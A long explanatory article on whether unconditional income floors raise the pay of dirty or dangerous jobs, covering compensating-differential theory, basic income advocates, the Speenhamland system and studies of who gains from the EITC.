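# Do unconditional income floors raise the pay of unpleasant work?

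## Income floors, unpleasant jobs and how pay is set

An income floor is a regular cash payment, or a guaranteed minimum income, that people receive with no duty to work. People who claim unemployment benefit can usually lose it if they turn down a suitable job, but someone with an income floor can turn down any job and keep the money. Economists and philosophers disagree about how a floor would affect the pay of dirty, dangerous or dull work. Some expect employers to have to pay more for it, some expect them to be able to pay less, and some doubt that pay would change much.

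The two main forms of income floor are a universal basic income, which goes in full to everyone whatever they earn, and a negative income tax, which shrinks as earnings rise and stops at a break-even income. The taper is the share of each extra dollar earned that comes off the payment. Under a negative income tax that guarantees $1,000 a month with a 50% taper, someone who earns nothing receives the full $1,000. Someone who earns $800 loses $400 of the payment, so they receive $600 and have $1,400 in total. The payment reaches zero at earnings of $2,000. A universal basic income of $1,000 would leave the person earning $800 with $1,800, but the government has to fund it, and a 50% tax on earnings would bring that person back to $1,400. The two forms can therefore have much the same effect on people below the break-even income. The important features are the size of the payment and how much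 of each extra dollar earned the recipient keeps.

### What makes a job unpleasant

Job conditions are everything about a job except its pay. Economists call the good ones amenities and the bad ones disamenities. Disamenities include danger, dirt, physical strain, monotony, night hours and low standing. Some of these are fairly easy to record. *Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams 2015), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes how Robert E. B. Lucas recorded them in the 1970s using the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which listed whether each of more than 14,000 jobs involved heat, fumes, noise, hazards, heavy exertion or repetition. Respect is harder to measure, but *Non-Wage Amenities* (Mas 2025), a review of the field, reports that dignity at work and a hostile climate strongly affect workers' choices.

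People also differ a good deal in which job conditions they mind. Among the studies Mas reviews, one found that single parents were more averse to risky occupations than other workers of the same gender. Another found that men in military combat roles wanted less money for a given risk of death than women or men in other roles did. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) found that workers agree on which firms pay the most but disagree on which they would prefer to work for. So no single amount of extra pay would compensate everyone for dirty or dangerous work, and the theory of pay has to start from these differences.

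### Smith's claim and Mill's objection

Adam Smith gave the classic account in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776). Chapter 10 of Book I opens with the claim that the advantages and disadvantages of the jobs in one neighbourhood, added together, must be "either perfectly equal or continually tending to equality". Smith argued that people would crowd into a trade that was plainly better than the rest and desert one that was plainly worse, so that its advantages would soon return to the common level.

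Smith discusses this in the part of the chapter called *Inequalities Arising from the Nature of the Employments Themselves*. He says a skilled blacksmith seldom earned as much in twelve hours as a collier, who was only a labourer, earned in eight, because the collier's work was dirtier, more dangerous and underground. Colliers on piece rates reputedly earned double the common wage at Newcastle and about three times the common wage in many parts of Scotland. Butchers were well paid for "a brutal and an odious business", and the public executioner was the best paid of all for the amount of work involved. Several of these claims are hearsay. The best supported is that London's coal-heavers could earn about four times the wage of common labour, which an inquiry had found.

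Smith limited his argument to cases where people are free to choose and change their trade, the trade is long established and in its ordinary state, and it is the worker's sole or main occupation. The last condition bears directly on income floors. Smith observed that people who get their living from one source will often do other work in their spare time for less than it normally pays. Scottish cottagers, whose masters gave them a house, a small garden, grass for a cow and perhaps an acre or two, were said to sell their spare hours for less than other labourers asked. Servants knitted stockings more cheaply than anyone could make them on a loom.

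Smith's cottagers and knitters are weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that an income floor raises pay, because neither group could have given up work altogether and kept their living. The cottage was partly payment for being on call (Smith counts it as a considerable part of the price of the cottagers' labour), and the knitters lived off another job. In chapter 8, Smith describes how this dependence on work affects a wage dispute. A master could live for a year or two on what he had already acquired, while "many workmen could not subsist a week" without employment.

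John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), quoted Smith's chapter at length and then rejected its general conclusion. Mill accepted that pay mostly makes up for bad conditions between jobs of about the same grade, filled by similar people. Across the labour market as a whole, he called this "altogether a false view of the state of facts". He wrote that the most exhausting and repulsive jobs were "paid the worst of all, because performed by those who have no choice". When there are more workers than jobs, the workers everyone wants can still pick and choose, and the others take what they can get. The more revolting the job, the more surely it goes to people every other employer has turned away. Schooling and social rank also kept people out of the better jobs. Mill reckoned that a copying clerk did work less than a tenth as hard as a bricklayer's labourer and earned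 more, partly because too few people had even the small education the post required.

Mill also said that Smith's rule would hold if workers were scarcer than jobs, because people would then take on generally disliked work only for "more than ordinary wages". Mill therefore objected more to Smith's picture of the labour market than to his reasoning.

Smith and Mill were partly describing different things. Smith was mostly asking what it takes to get a person into the worse of two jobs when both are open, while Mill was asking who ends up in the worst jobs and what they earn there. Both can be right, and the American economist Sherwin Rosen, in a passage quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, gave a further reason why. People who can command high pay give up some of it for better conditions, so low-paid jobs tend to be the worst ones even if every worker would want extra money to take a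 worse job. This makes the extra pay very hard to see in wage data, and attempts to measure it have faced what Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, calls "persistent credibility challenges".

### Rosen's theory and the marginal worker

A compensating differential is the extra pay needed to make a worker as willing to take a worse job as a better one. From the 1970s on, Rosen developed Smith's chapter into a formal theory of these differentials. According to McLaughlin (2020), in *Sherwin Rosen*, he preferred Smith's term, "equalizing differences". In *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets*, Rosen (1996) presented the theory as an account of which workers take which jobs.

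In the simplest version, which Williams sets out, there are two kinds of job, clean and dirty, and workers are equally productive and differ only in how much they mind dirt. *Z* is the extra spending money that would make a given worker indifferent between the two jobs, and Δw is the gap between the dirty wage and the clean one. Δw is the same for everyone, so workers take the dirty job if it is larger than their own *Z*. Cleaning up the workplace reduces an employer's output per worker by *B*, so employers leave it dirty if *B* is larger than Δw. If G(Δw) is the share of workers whose *Z* is below the gap, and F(Δw) is the share of employers whose *B* is below it, the wage gap settles where G(Δw) = 1 − F(Δw). At that point, the share of workers willing to do dirty work equals the share of employers who still want it done.

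Suppose ten people could do a dirty job, and the least extra pay they would accept for it rises in one-dollar steps from $1 an hour for the least squeamish to $10 for the most squeamish. The average is $5.50, but employers with three dirty jobs to fill need to offer only $3 extra. The person who wants exactly $3 is the marginal worker, the last one employers need to attract, and that person's preferences set the going rate. The person who would have done the job for $1 extra also gets $3, and economists call the additional $2 a rent. If the seven people who want $4 or more came to dislike the work twice as much, the premium would still be $3.

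The average worker is therefore a poor guide to pay. Williams points out that the average person who has chosen the dirty job is far from indifferent and would stay in it even if the premium changed substantially. Mas gives an example in which confusing the average worker with the marginal one would mislead. If employers make many workplaces safer because injuries have become expensive, the premium for the remaining dangerous jobs should fall, because the marginal worker in those jobs now minds risk less, even though workers in general value safety as much as before.

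The same goes for a floor. Suppose the person who wanted $3 holds out for $5 once the payments arrive, and nobody else changes their mind. The premium can rise to $4 at most, because the next person will come for that. If one of the three employers can clean up the job for $3.50 an hour, it will do so, and the premium will rise only to about $3.50, an increase of about 50 cents. If the premium were any lower, that employer would go back to looking for someone to do the work dirty.

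All this assumes that workers know what the jobs are like and can move freely between them, which Mill denied. Mas thinks that real labour markets are not perfectly competitive. The point about the marginal worker holds up better against that criticism than the equilibrium does, because an employer who is short of staff still has to attract the next worker.

### What money does to a worker's terms

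The reservation wage is the lowest pay at which a person will accept a given job. Heckman (2023), in lecture slides on imperfect competition between employers, uses a related measure, the lowest wage at which a worker would stay with their present firm. Somebody might want $15 an hour for a clean job and $18 for a dirty one, which makes their compensating differential, or premium, $3. Suppose a floor raises those figures to $17 and $20. Both jobs now cost an employer more, but the premium is still $3. If the figures instead become $15 and $20, the premium rises to $5 and the cost of the clean job doesn't change. The claim that a floor would raise the pay of unpleasant work can mean either of these, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

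A floor can alter these figures in two ways. The income effect is the change in how much people work, or in which jobs, when they have more money but the reward for each hour stays the same. It can make people work less and be choosier about jobs. An extra dollar usually matters less to people who have more money, so they need more dollars to accept the same dirty job. Suppose a worker wants a tenth more spending money before accepting such a job. On $1,500 a month, that is $150. If a floor adds $1,000 and the worker still wants a tenth more, it is $250. How far real people behave like this is an empirical matter. Mas cites work by Daniel Hamermesh, who found that night work fell sharply between the early 1970s and the early 1990s and attributed this to rising incomes. That finding concerns how many people worked at night, not what they earned, and they were not receiving unconditional payments.

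The substitution effect is the change in how much people work when an hour of work pays more or less after tax and taper. This effect depends on the form of the floor. With a 50% taper, a recipient keeps only $1.50 of a $3 hourly premium, so a marginal worker who wants to keep $3 would need a premium of $6. A universal basic income has no taper, though the tax that funds it can also reduce how much of the premium workers keep. The income and substitution effects both influence labour supply, which is how many people are willing to work, and for how many hours, at a given wage.

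### From the payment to the wage

An income floor can raise the pay of unpleasant jobs only if recipients become choosier, fewer people then apply for those jobs, and employers respond by raising pay rather than in some other way.

A recipient becomes choosier when the lowest wage they would accept for an unpleasant job (their reservation wage) goes up. Working fewer hours doesn't necessarily mean this has happened, because a recipient may cut back at a job they like, or use the money to search longer and then take the best-paid offer, even if the work is unpleasant.

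Even if recipients become choosier about jobs, a small trial may not raise pay. When a trial pays a few hundred people in a large city, employers can still hire from nearly all the other applicants at almost the old rate. To detect an effect on pay, researchers need something closer to a saturation site, a trial area where every resident is eligible for the floor.

Employers who run short of applicants can raise pay, make the work less unpleasant, change the shifts or eliminate the job. Mas stresses that firms adjust many things at once. In one study he cites, as much as 40% of the adjustment after safety inspections came through fringe benefits rather than wages. Another, of union contracts in Canada, found that higher taxes were associated with more clauses on workers' rights and lower pay before tax, presumably because raises are taxed and better working conditions are not. Under a negative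 income tax, the taper also takes part of a raise, so an employer whose applicants are mostly recipients has some reason to spend on conditions before pay.

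## The case that a floor raises the pay of unpleasant work

Van der Veen and Van Parijs argued in *A Capitalist Road to Communism* (1986) that an income floor would raise the pay of unpleasant work and lower that of pleasant work. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, in *Basic Income as a Socialist Project*, credits their article with starting the modern discussion of basic income. Several writers have since reached similar conclusions about pay with simpler arguments.

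### Good jobs and bad jobs in the 1986 argument

Wages were a side issue for van der Veen and Van Parijs. They asked whether a capitalist country could reach what Marx called the higher stage of communism without going through socialism first. By communism they meant a society in which everyone has enough for their basic needs and nobody's share depends on how much they work. They proposed to get there through a universal basic income, which they called a universal grant. In an excerpt reprinted in the anthology *Basic Income* (Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues, 2013), they also considered topping up any household whose income falls below a minimum, but rejected that approach. A household on such a top-up gains nothing from a small raise, because the payment shrinks by the same amount.

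In a passage quoted in Frase's *Curious Utopias* (2013), Van der Veen and Van Parijs suppose that a government could cover everyone's "fundamental needs" without sending the economy into a downward spiral. Employers would then have to pay more for "unattractive, unrewarding work", because nobody would need to take it to survive. They could pay less for attractive work, because people with enough to live on could accept a good job for very little pay. Because drudgery would cost more, employers looking for profit would put more effort into machines and working methods that reduce it.

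The prediction is therefore about the pay gap between pleasant and unpleasant jobs. Average pay could rise or fall, depending on how many jobs of each kind there are, so a study that found no change in average pay would not count against the prediction. Evidence against it might come from a study that followed the pay of abattoir workers and librarians separately.

Van Parijs (1995) argued in *Real Freedom for All* that a larger payment makes it easier for someone to become self-employed, work part-time or accept a lower wage for a job with a feature they particularly value, such as training.

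Frase follows the 1986 argument to its end, where employers automate the unpleasant jobs, people do the pleasant ones without pay, and wage labour gradually disappears. The tax base for the payments disappears too, but by then people hardly need them. Frase calls this a utopia and notes that it leaves out business owners' resistance to losing their profits and power, possible ecological limits to abundance, and the risk that much of the "voluntary" work could fall to women. Van der Veen himself reworked the argument with Groot in *Revisiting the capitalist road to communism* (2024), which added automation and noted that welfare capitalism had become more unequal and less hospitable to basic income since 1986. The claim about pay requires only a payment that people can live on, not this long-run story.

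### The power to say no

The American philosopher Karl Widerquist argues in *Universal Basic Income* (2024) that most people have to work for someone who owns resources. They own no land or other resources they could live off, and the law stops them from using other people's without permission. Because they have no alternative, they accept lower pay, longer hours and worse conditions than they otherwise would, and some put up with danger or sexual harassment. A basic income large enough to live on would give everyone the "power to say no" to paid work, so employers with work that needs doing would have to attract people with good pay, good conditions, respect or the chance of promotion. Widerquist suggests that if employers could fill a job only because people feared homelessness, perhaps nobody needs to do it.

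Mill thought the worst jobs paid so badly because the people in them had no choice, and a floor would give them one. Widerquist in effect claims that Smith's rule, that unpleasant work pays more, would start to hold at the bottom of the labour market once people there could afford to turn jobs down.

Green (2023), in *Basic Income and the Labour Market*, quotes two other supporters who make the argument. Evelyn Forget, a leading Canadian advocate of basic income, expects some people to leave low-paid and unpleasant jobs, and employers to improve the terms of the jobs that somebody has to do. Annie Lowrey, who wrote *Give People Money*, asks why anyone with a guaranteed $1,000 a month would take a crummy job at $7.25 an hour.

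The power to refuse unpleasant work could lead to better terms without raising pay, though. The philosopher Michael Howard, in the anthology that Widerquist and colleagues edited, expects that this power will push employers, including worker-owned firms, to make work more bearable. An employer could do that by installing decent ventilation instead of giving a raise.

Widerquist has always argued for a payment that people can live on, and Wright assumes one that would support a "respectable, no frills" life, so neither argument applies to a payment of $50 a month.

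### How refusing could raise pay

*When Poverty Disappears* (Calnitsky 2016), a dissertation on a guaranteed-income experiment in Manitoba in the 1970s, describes three ways in which being able to leave a job could raise pay. Workers could bargain for more from their present employer. Some people could quit or cut their hours, leaving employers to compete for fewer workers. Job seekers could hold out for a better offer than the lowest one. Calnitsky thinks some or all of these may operate together. He found that the wages firms offered rose a lot in the town where everyone was eligible and changed little in the comparison towns.

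These mechanisms would have different effects on pay and hours. If workers only bargain harder, pay can rise without a change in hours or employment. But their threat to leave has to be believable, and Green doubts that it would be with a payment set at about the poverty line. If people work less, hours should fall before pay rises, in pleasant jobs as well as unpleasant ones, because people can cut their hours anywhere. Fred Block and Jeff Manza, whom Calnitsky quotes, make this argument for a negative income tax, saying that people with more security would work fewer hours and the labour market as a whole would tighten.

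An income floor affects unpleasant work most directly by making applicants choosier. Applicants who can wait are likely to pass over the worst vacancies first, so employers have to offer more to fill them. A trial that measured only hours worked would not detect this if the applicants all eventually found other jobs.

Wright adds that a basic income would strengthen unions as well as individual workers, because it would tighten labour markets and act as a strike fund that never runs out. Unions often bargain over working conditions as well as pay, so the result could also be safer work at the same wage.

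Calnitsky searched business archives to see what employers expected. In 1970 the Canadian Chamber of Commerce told the country's Senate that it opposed universal payments to everyone below the poverty line. It was moderately favourable to a vaguer supplement associated with the economist Milton Friedman, provided that this replaced existing welfare programmes. Calnitsky found the same pattern elsewhere. Business groups in Canada and the United States would sometimes support a floor that was small or came with work requirements, but they opposed a generous, unconditional one. Employers would take these positions if they thought a generous floor would raise their wage bill, but this is fairly weak evidence because they had other reasons to object. By 1974 the Chamber's stated worry was that a guaranteed income for everybody would undermine the work ethic.

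### A worked example

None of these writers says how much more an unpleasant job would have to pay, but a small calculation gives an idea. Suppose a worker can choose between an ordinary job at $1,600 a month and a bad job, and that their satisfaction is ln(income) in the ordinary job and ln(income) − *c* in the bad one, where *c* is how much they dislike the bad job. The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount whenever income rises by the same percentage. If, with no floor, the worker would need at least $1,760 to take the bad job, then *c* is ln(1.1), or about 0.095, and the worker always needs 10% more income in the bad job to be as satisfied as in the ordinary one.

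Now the government introduces a universal basic income of $1,000 a month. The worker has $2,600 in the ordinary job, so they need 10% more, $2,860, in the bad one. The basic income covers $1,000 of that, and the job has to pay the other $1,860.

Under a negative income tax with a $1,000 guarantee and a 50% taper, a worker who earns $1,600 loses $800 of the payment and keeps $200, for a total income of $1,800. They need a total income of $1,980 in the bad job. Since their income there is $1,000 plus half of what they earn, the job has to pay $1,960.

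| | Income in the ordinary job | Income needed in the bad job | What the bad job must pay | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | $1,600 | $1,760 | $1,760 | $160 |
| Basic income of $1,000 | $2,600 | $2,860 | $1,860 | $260 |
| Guarantee of $1,000, 50% taper | $1,800 | $1,980 | $1,960 | $360 |

For the universal basic income, the calculation reduces to a simple formula:

premium = (ordinary pay + floor) × 10%

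With a taper, the floor in this formula becomes the guarantee divided by the share of each extra dollar that the worker keeps. Here that is $1,000 ÷ 0.5 = $2,000, which gives ($1,600 + $2,000) × 10% = $360. This version holds only while both jobs pay less than the break-even income, here $2,000.

The premium rises for different reasons under the two floors. Under the basic income, the whole increase is an income effect. The negative income tax leaves the worker only $200 better off in the ordinary job, and they want $180 of extra spending money to take the bad job, just $20 more than with no floor. But they keep only half of any extra pay, so the employer has to offer $360. Nearly all of this increase comes from the taper, and the worker is no better off in the bad job than in the ordinary one.

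The basic income raises the premium by more than 60%, but it raises the bad job's total pay by only about 6%, from $1,760 to $1,860. The negative income tax raises that total pay by about 11%. A study with noisy wage data could easily miss effects of that size.

The same arithmetic gives the other half of the 1986 prediction, that pleasant work will pay less. Suppose the worker would need 1.1 times as much income in the ordinary job to be as satisfied as in a pleasant one. They would do the pleasant job for about $1,455 a month with no floor and about $1,364 with the basic income. Someone who, with no floor, would do a job they love for $615 when they could earn $1,600 elsewhere would do it for nothing once they had the $1,000.

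All of this assumes that the extra money people want for a bad job rises in proportion to their income. People with higher incomes generally want more money to accept a given risk of death, but the sum need not rise proportionally. If a 10% rise in income raised it by only about 5%, the basic income would raise the premium to about $204 instead of $260. Green treats distaste for dirty work as a fixed sum, the same for a rich worker as for a poor one. On that assumption, the basic income in this example would leave the premium at $160, and the negative income tax would raise it to $320 through the taper alone. Hamermesh found that people did less night work as incomes rose, which is evidence against a fixed sum, at least for night work, but does not show how fast the sum rises.

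### What the example leaves out

The calculation assumes that the ordinary job still pays $1,600, but employers might lower that. If ordinary pay fell to $1,500 after the basic income began, the premium would be $250, but the bad job would pay $1,750, $10 less than before the floor. Unpleasant work can therefore gain relative to other work and still pay less than it used to. The main disagreement with those who expect a floor to subsidise employers is over whether ordinary pay would fall like this.

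Employers can also improve the job. If the improvement costs $200 a month per worker, an employer would lose money by making it while the premium is $160, but would save money once the premium reaches $260. The bad job would then disappear along with its premium. Van der Veen and Van Parijs relied on this response. A successful floor might therefore leave few badly paid, unpleasant jobs to measure.

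Some workers would not get the floor. Green points out that every basic income proposal for Canada has excluded some people or set conditions, such as permanent residency. If employers can fill their bad jobs with people who don't qualify, the marginal worker still wants $160 extra, so the premium stays at $160.

Funding the floor through income tax can raise the premium further. Widerquist and colleagues illustrate a basic income with a flat tax of one-third on all other income. At that rate, a worker with the $1,000 payment would need a premium of $310 before tax, compared with $260 if the floor were funded another way. The tax acts like a taper. With no floor, the same tax would leave the premium at $160.

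### What people can fall back on already

The example compares two jobs, but Widerquist is mostly concerned with people who would like to refuse both. The same approach can cover them. Suppose someone will take a job only if it leaves them with at least twice the money they would have at home. A person with no other income will take the job at any wage, because twice nothing is nothing. This exaggerates Widerquist's point, since most people have some savings or family. With a basic income of $1,000, the same person needs $2,000 in total, so the job has to pay at least $1,000.

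However, many people out of work already receive benefits that they lose when they find a job. If someone receives $1,000 in benefits and would lose all of it on starting work, a job would have to pay $2,000 to leave them $1,000 better off. In practice they might settle for less, since they could lose the benefits by refusing a suitable job. Even so, replacing the benefits with a basic income of the same size, which they would keep after starting work, could make them willing to work for lower pay.

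Groot, in *Basic Income Confronted with Some Popular Ideas of Justice*, makes this argument about welfare states with conditional benefits. He says that under the existing rules, the benefit level may be the main influence on the lowest wage that low-skilled unemployed people will accept. Under a basic income, they would keep the payment whether or not they worked and would only have to weigh the job's effort and unpleasantness against its rewards, so the lowest wage they would accept would depend on the job. Groot quotes the philosopher Brian Barry, who thought people might take a job that everyone could see was worthwhile, even at pay that nobody could now afford to accept.

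Green reaches a similar result with a model in which workers and employers bargain over each wage. In it, a basic income raises wages compared with no support. Compared with Canadian welfare payments, which fall by almost a dollar for each dollar people earn, it lowers the lowest wages and raises those somewhat higher up. The case that a floor raises the pay of unpleasant work is therefore strongest for people who now get nothing when they turn a job down.

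## The case that employers would pay less

If the government covers part of someone's rent, that person can afford to take a job that pays less. When many people can do this, more of them compete for low-paid jobs, and employers can fill those jobs at lower wages. Some of the money meant for workers then goes to their employers. Many who make this argument want the state to do more for poor people, and fear that an income floor would subsidize bad employers.

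### How the subsidy would work

Suppose a person needs $1,500 a month to live in a town, and would rather move in with relatives elsewhere than work there for less. If a floor gives them $400 a month, they can stay and take a job that pays $1,100. If enough people are in this position, employers can cut the wage from $1,500 to $1,100, and the employers gain the whole $400. With a floor of $1,500, the person could live in the town without a job and wouldn't need to accept a pay cut. The argument therefore works best for payments that are too small to live on.

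Howell's version of this argument, in *Block and Manza on the Negative Income Tax* (1997), depends more on public opinion than on anyone's budget. Block and Manza had argued that a negative income tax would tighten the labour market. In passages that Calnitsky quotes, Howell replied that it was "really a grown-up version" of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), the main US top-up for low-paid workers. He expected it to lower "the minimum socially acceptable wage", presumably because people object less to a low wage if they know the state will add to it. He wanted to strengthen workers' voice in their jobs rather than their ability to leave.

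Calnitsky found the same worry among Canadians. Margaret Young of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives wrote in 2009 that a guaranteed income would amount to "a simple employer subsidization". Ed Schreyer, the premier of Manitoba, asked in 1971 whether a guaranteed income would lead employers to hold back raises, and this question was one of his main reasons for running the province's trial. Canadian trade unions shared the concern later in the 1970s, although in 1970 they had paid for radio advertisements on fourteen stations calling for a guaranteed income.

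### Speenhamland

Howell and Young both pointed to the Speenhamland system of English poor relief. In May 1795 the squires of Berkshire decreed that poor people should be entitled to a minimum income based on the price of bread and the size of the family. If a labourer's wages fell short, the parish made up the difference out of local taxes.

*In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (Block and Somers, 2003) illustrates how Marx and Engels thought parish wage supplements lowered wages. A farmer pays a labourer eight shillings a week and the parish adds four. The farmer then realises he can pay seven, because the parish will add five. The labourer's family has twelve shillings either way, so he has little reason to object.

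The story became famous through Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation*, which treats Speenhamland as the prelude to modern capitalism (Rodriguez 2014, *From Public Charity to Putting the Poor to Work*). When President Richard Nixon's staff were working on a guaranteed income for families, an aide, Martin Anderson, circulated extracts from Polanyi, and Nixon had the history checked.

The evidence that Speenhamland lowered wages is poor. Much of it comes from a Royal Commission of 1834, which sent out a questionnaire and published hundreds of stories from parish officials, most of them clergymen. Block and Somers describe its methods as unsystematic and ideologically driven. Marx and Engels rejected the commission's explanation that relief made people idle, but they relied on its report for the facts. Historians began to challenge the report in the 1960s, starting with Mark Blaug, who argued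 that parishes topped up wages because wages were already low. Block and Somers conclude from four decades of this research that the system could not have had the effects blamed on it, including falling wages. Historians disagree about how many parishes adopted the system.

The farmer's arithmetic still works, but it depends on a taper of 100%. Under Speenhamland's rules, a worker whose pay fell by a shilling got the whole shilling back. Under a negative income tax with a 50% taper, a worker whose pay falls by a dollar gets back 50 cents. Under a universal basic income, the worker gets nothing back, and so has as much reason to resist the cut as before the basic income was introduced.

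In 2017, Frederick Pitts, Lorena Lombardozzi and Neil Warner called Speenhamland an experiment in a kind of basic income. Malcolm Torry, a leading British advocate of basic income, replied with a similar distinction, saying that the parish brought each household up to a specified income and that the modern equivalents are Britain's Working Tax Credits and Universal Credit.

### How much of the EITC goes to employers

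The EITC is a better documented precedent. It went to 24 million US taxpayers in 2025 and cost $67 billion, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *What Is the Earned Income Tax Credit?* A family with no earnings gets nothing. The credit grows as earnings rise, levels off and then tapers away, so it should draw people into work. *The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC)*, a research review by Nichols and Rothstein (2015), reports that it does so for single mothers, but has a smaller negative effect on married mothers' work and almost no effect on men's.

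Employers can gain from the credit without ever handling it. Suppose low-paid workers earn $10 an hour and a new credit adds $1. Suppose too that people offer 0.7% more work for each 1% rise in what they take home, and that employers want 0.3% more work for each 1% fall in the wage. In the textbook model, which assumes that all workers get the credit, the employers' share of it is:

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3) = 70%

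With a $1 credit, the wage falls from $10 to about $9.30. Workers take home about $10.30, so they gain 30 cents from the credit. If a few workers didn't qualify for it, they would also earn about $9.30 and be worse off than before.

Rothstein (2010), in *Is the EITC as Good as an NIT?*, worked this out for the actual credit. The working-paper version, *Is the EITC Equivalent to an NIT?* (2009), describes the method. Rothstein took US survey data on women's work and pay in 1992, just before a large expansion of the credit, and divided the women into separate labour markets by education, age and marital status. He simulated the effect of spending one more dollar on the EITC, or one more dollar on a negative income tax (NIT) for families with children. He based his assumptions about how workers and employers would respond on earlier research. For employers, he assumed that they want 0.3% more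 work for each 1% fall in the wage, a figure he had estimated from the 1990s expansion.

| Who gains or loses from $1 of extra spending | EITC | Negative income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Women with children | +$0.83 | +$1.32 |
| Women without children | −$0.18 | +$0.23 |
| Employers | +$0.36 | −$0.55 |

These figures include the value people put on their free time. If only income after tax is counted, a dollar spent on the EITC raises women's incomes by 73 cents, and a dollar spent on the negative income tax raises them by $1.39. Employers capture an especially large share, 55%, of each extra dollar that goes to single mothers, the credit's main target.

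Rothstein's simulation covers low-paid work in general and does not sort jobs by how dirty or dangerous they are. If pay fell equally in pleasant and unpleasant jobs, the premium for the unpleasant ones would stay the same, although the people in them would earn less.

Other estimates of the wage effect vary widely. Leigh (2010), in *Who Benefits from the Earned Income Tax Credit?*, compared US states that add their own supplements to the credit, and found that a 10% more generous credit went with a 5% fall in the wages of high-school dropouts. Rothstein notes that Leigh took this to mean that employers capture the whole credit or more. In the textbook model, employers can't capture more than the whole credit, so something else may have been pushing wages down in those states.

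Watson (2021) argues in *The General Equilibrium Incidence of the Earned Income Tax Credit* that Rothstein's method makes the credit look worse than it is. When more low-skilled people work, the people who work alongside them become more productive, and employers want more of both. In slides from the same project, Watson (2020) estimated that wages fall by 37 cents per dollar of new spending without these knock-on effects and by 28 cents with them.

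The credit may not even bring many people into work. Watson cites research by Henrik Kleven, who examined every state and federal change to the EITC and found clear increases in employment only after the 1993 expansion, when other policies and the economy were changing too. If few people enter work because of the credit, it gives employers little opportunity to lower wages.

Three newer studies look at credits paid through employers. In Britain, the Working Families' Tax Credit replaced a smaller benefit in 1999, and employers began paying it along with wages. Azmat (2019), in *Incidence, salience, and spillovers*, found that employers took about 38% of the gains. They cut the wages of men who claimed the credit by 30% of its value, compared with similar men who did not, and the other 8% came from a small fall in everyone's wages. The increase in the credit had almost no effect on wages.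 Azmat attributes the cuts to employers now being able to see who was getting the credit and how much.

Garriga and Tortarolo (2024), in *Wage Effects of Means-Tested Transfers*, studied Argentina, where the government gradually took over child benefit payments from employers. Employers captured 5 to 13% of the money while they were paying it out. Zurla (2024), in *Firm-Level Incidence of Earned Income Tax Credits*, studied an €80 monthly bonus that Italian employers had to add to the pay of low earners. Firms where most staff qualified kept around 30% more of it than firms where fewer did, mainly by giving existing workers smaller raises and fewer promotions. This comparison would miss any fall in pay that affected all firms equally.

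A government that paid an income floor straight into people's bank accounts would avoid the pay-packet effect. But employers would still know that everyone received it, and roughly how much it was. Workers would need to be able to leave their jobs to keep their wages from falling.

### Money for working and money for everyone

Calnitsky replies that Howell and the other critics make a "category error" when they compare a guaranteed income with the EITC, because people get the EITC only if they work but would get a guaranteed income even if they refused to. He also rejects Howell's choice between voice and exit, because workers find it easier to speak up if they can afford to quit.

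Someone who gets $800 a month from a partner and will take a job only if it at least doubles their income has a reservation wage, the lowest pay they will accept, of $800 a month. If the government offers $500 a month only to people who work, their reservation wage falls to $300. If it offers $500 to everyone, they have $1,300 without working, and their reservation wage rises to $1,300.

In *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026), the economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner apply this to bargaining. Workers with better alternatives to their job can get a larger share of what the job is worth to both sides. A floor improves those alternatives, while a credit that people lose along with their job worsens them. Kasy and Lehner argue that a basic income would lower wages only if it worsened people's alternatives or brought more people into work.

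Rothstein's simulation supports this, because in it the negative income tax moves money from employers to workers. More than 40% of the payments go to families with no earnings, and everyone who receives them has a reason to work less. Watson disagrees with Rothstein about which policy is better, finding that the EITC adds more to total after-tax earnings. That is a reason to prefer the EITC, but it isn't evidence that a negative income tax would lower wages.

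### Where the subsidy argument survives

Rothstein's model left out all other welfare programmes, so his negative income tax went to people who otherwise received nothing. Groot argues that for people who lose their benefits when they find a job, replacing those benefits with a basic income of the same size can make them willing to work for less, as critics fear. If someone will start work only when it doubles their income, the floor would have to be twice the old benefit to keep their reservation wage the same.

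A floor that replaces benefits could send more people into low-paid work. Finland ran a trial that let unemployed people keep their payment when they found a job. Calnitsky found that the most common reason American business groups gave for supporting a negative income tax was that it would encourage work more than existing welfare did.

Employers might also gain if a floor made people care less about pay. An employer who cuts wages usually loses some staff, but if recipients were less likely to leave over money because they were better off, the employer could cut wages further. Kasy and Lehner think this is possible in theory but found no sign of it in a German trial that paid €1,200 a month.

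A taper could have a similar effect. If a worker keeps only half of each raise, raises attract fewer people, so an employer with few competitors has less reason to offer them. Azmat cites a model by Alan Manning in which making taxes more progressive, without raising more revenue, lowers the average wage employers pay. But in the earlier worked example, which assumed a competitive market, a taper raised the premium for a bad job. Which effect is larger depends on how many other employers workers can turn to.

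A legal minimum wage would limit the losses in all of these cases. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, argues that employers can't cut pay to capture the EITC if the minimum wage is high enough.

The argument is most convincing for payments that are small or that come with a duty to work, and the Canadian critics often faced proposals of that kind. In 1973 Marc Lalonde, the federal health and welfare minister, warned manufacturers that people would attack his plan as a subsidy for low-wage employers. He was referring to a separate supplement for the working poor. In 1985 a royal commission proposed a "universal" income security programme that would have abolished nearly all the government's existing income support. It offered low payments to people able to work, and suggested that they might have to work, look for work or join a job-creation project. The unions fought it with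 good reason, since recipients could not have lived on the payment and might have lost it by refusing a job.

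## The case that pay would hardly move

A universal basic income is paid whether or not the recipient has a job. Someone who would have lost €1,000 a month by quitting before the payments began will still lose €1,000 a month afterwards, so it isn't obvious why an employer should offer them more, or why they should accept less. This is the simplest reason to expect pay to stay about the same. Sceptics also point out that bad jobs mostly pay badly already, and that the freedom to quit is of little use to people who have no better alternative.

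### The same money in work and out of it

If a worker with no other income produces €2,000 a month for an employer, and the two split the gain from the job equally, the wage is €1,000. If the government then gives unemployed people €500 a month, which they lose when they start work, the job adds only €1,500 to the pair's combined income. The worker gets half of that plus the €500 they give up, so the wage rises to €1,250. A basic income of €500 would leave the wage at €1,000, because the worker keeps it either way and the job still adds €2,000.

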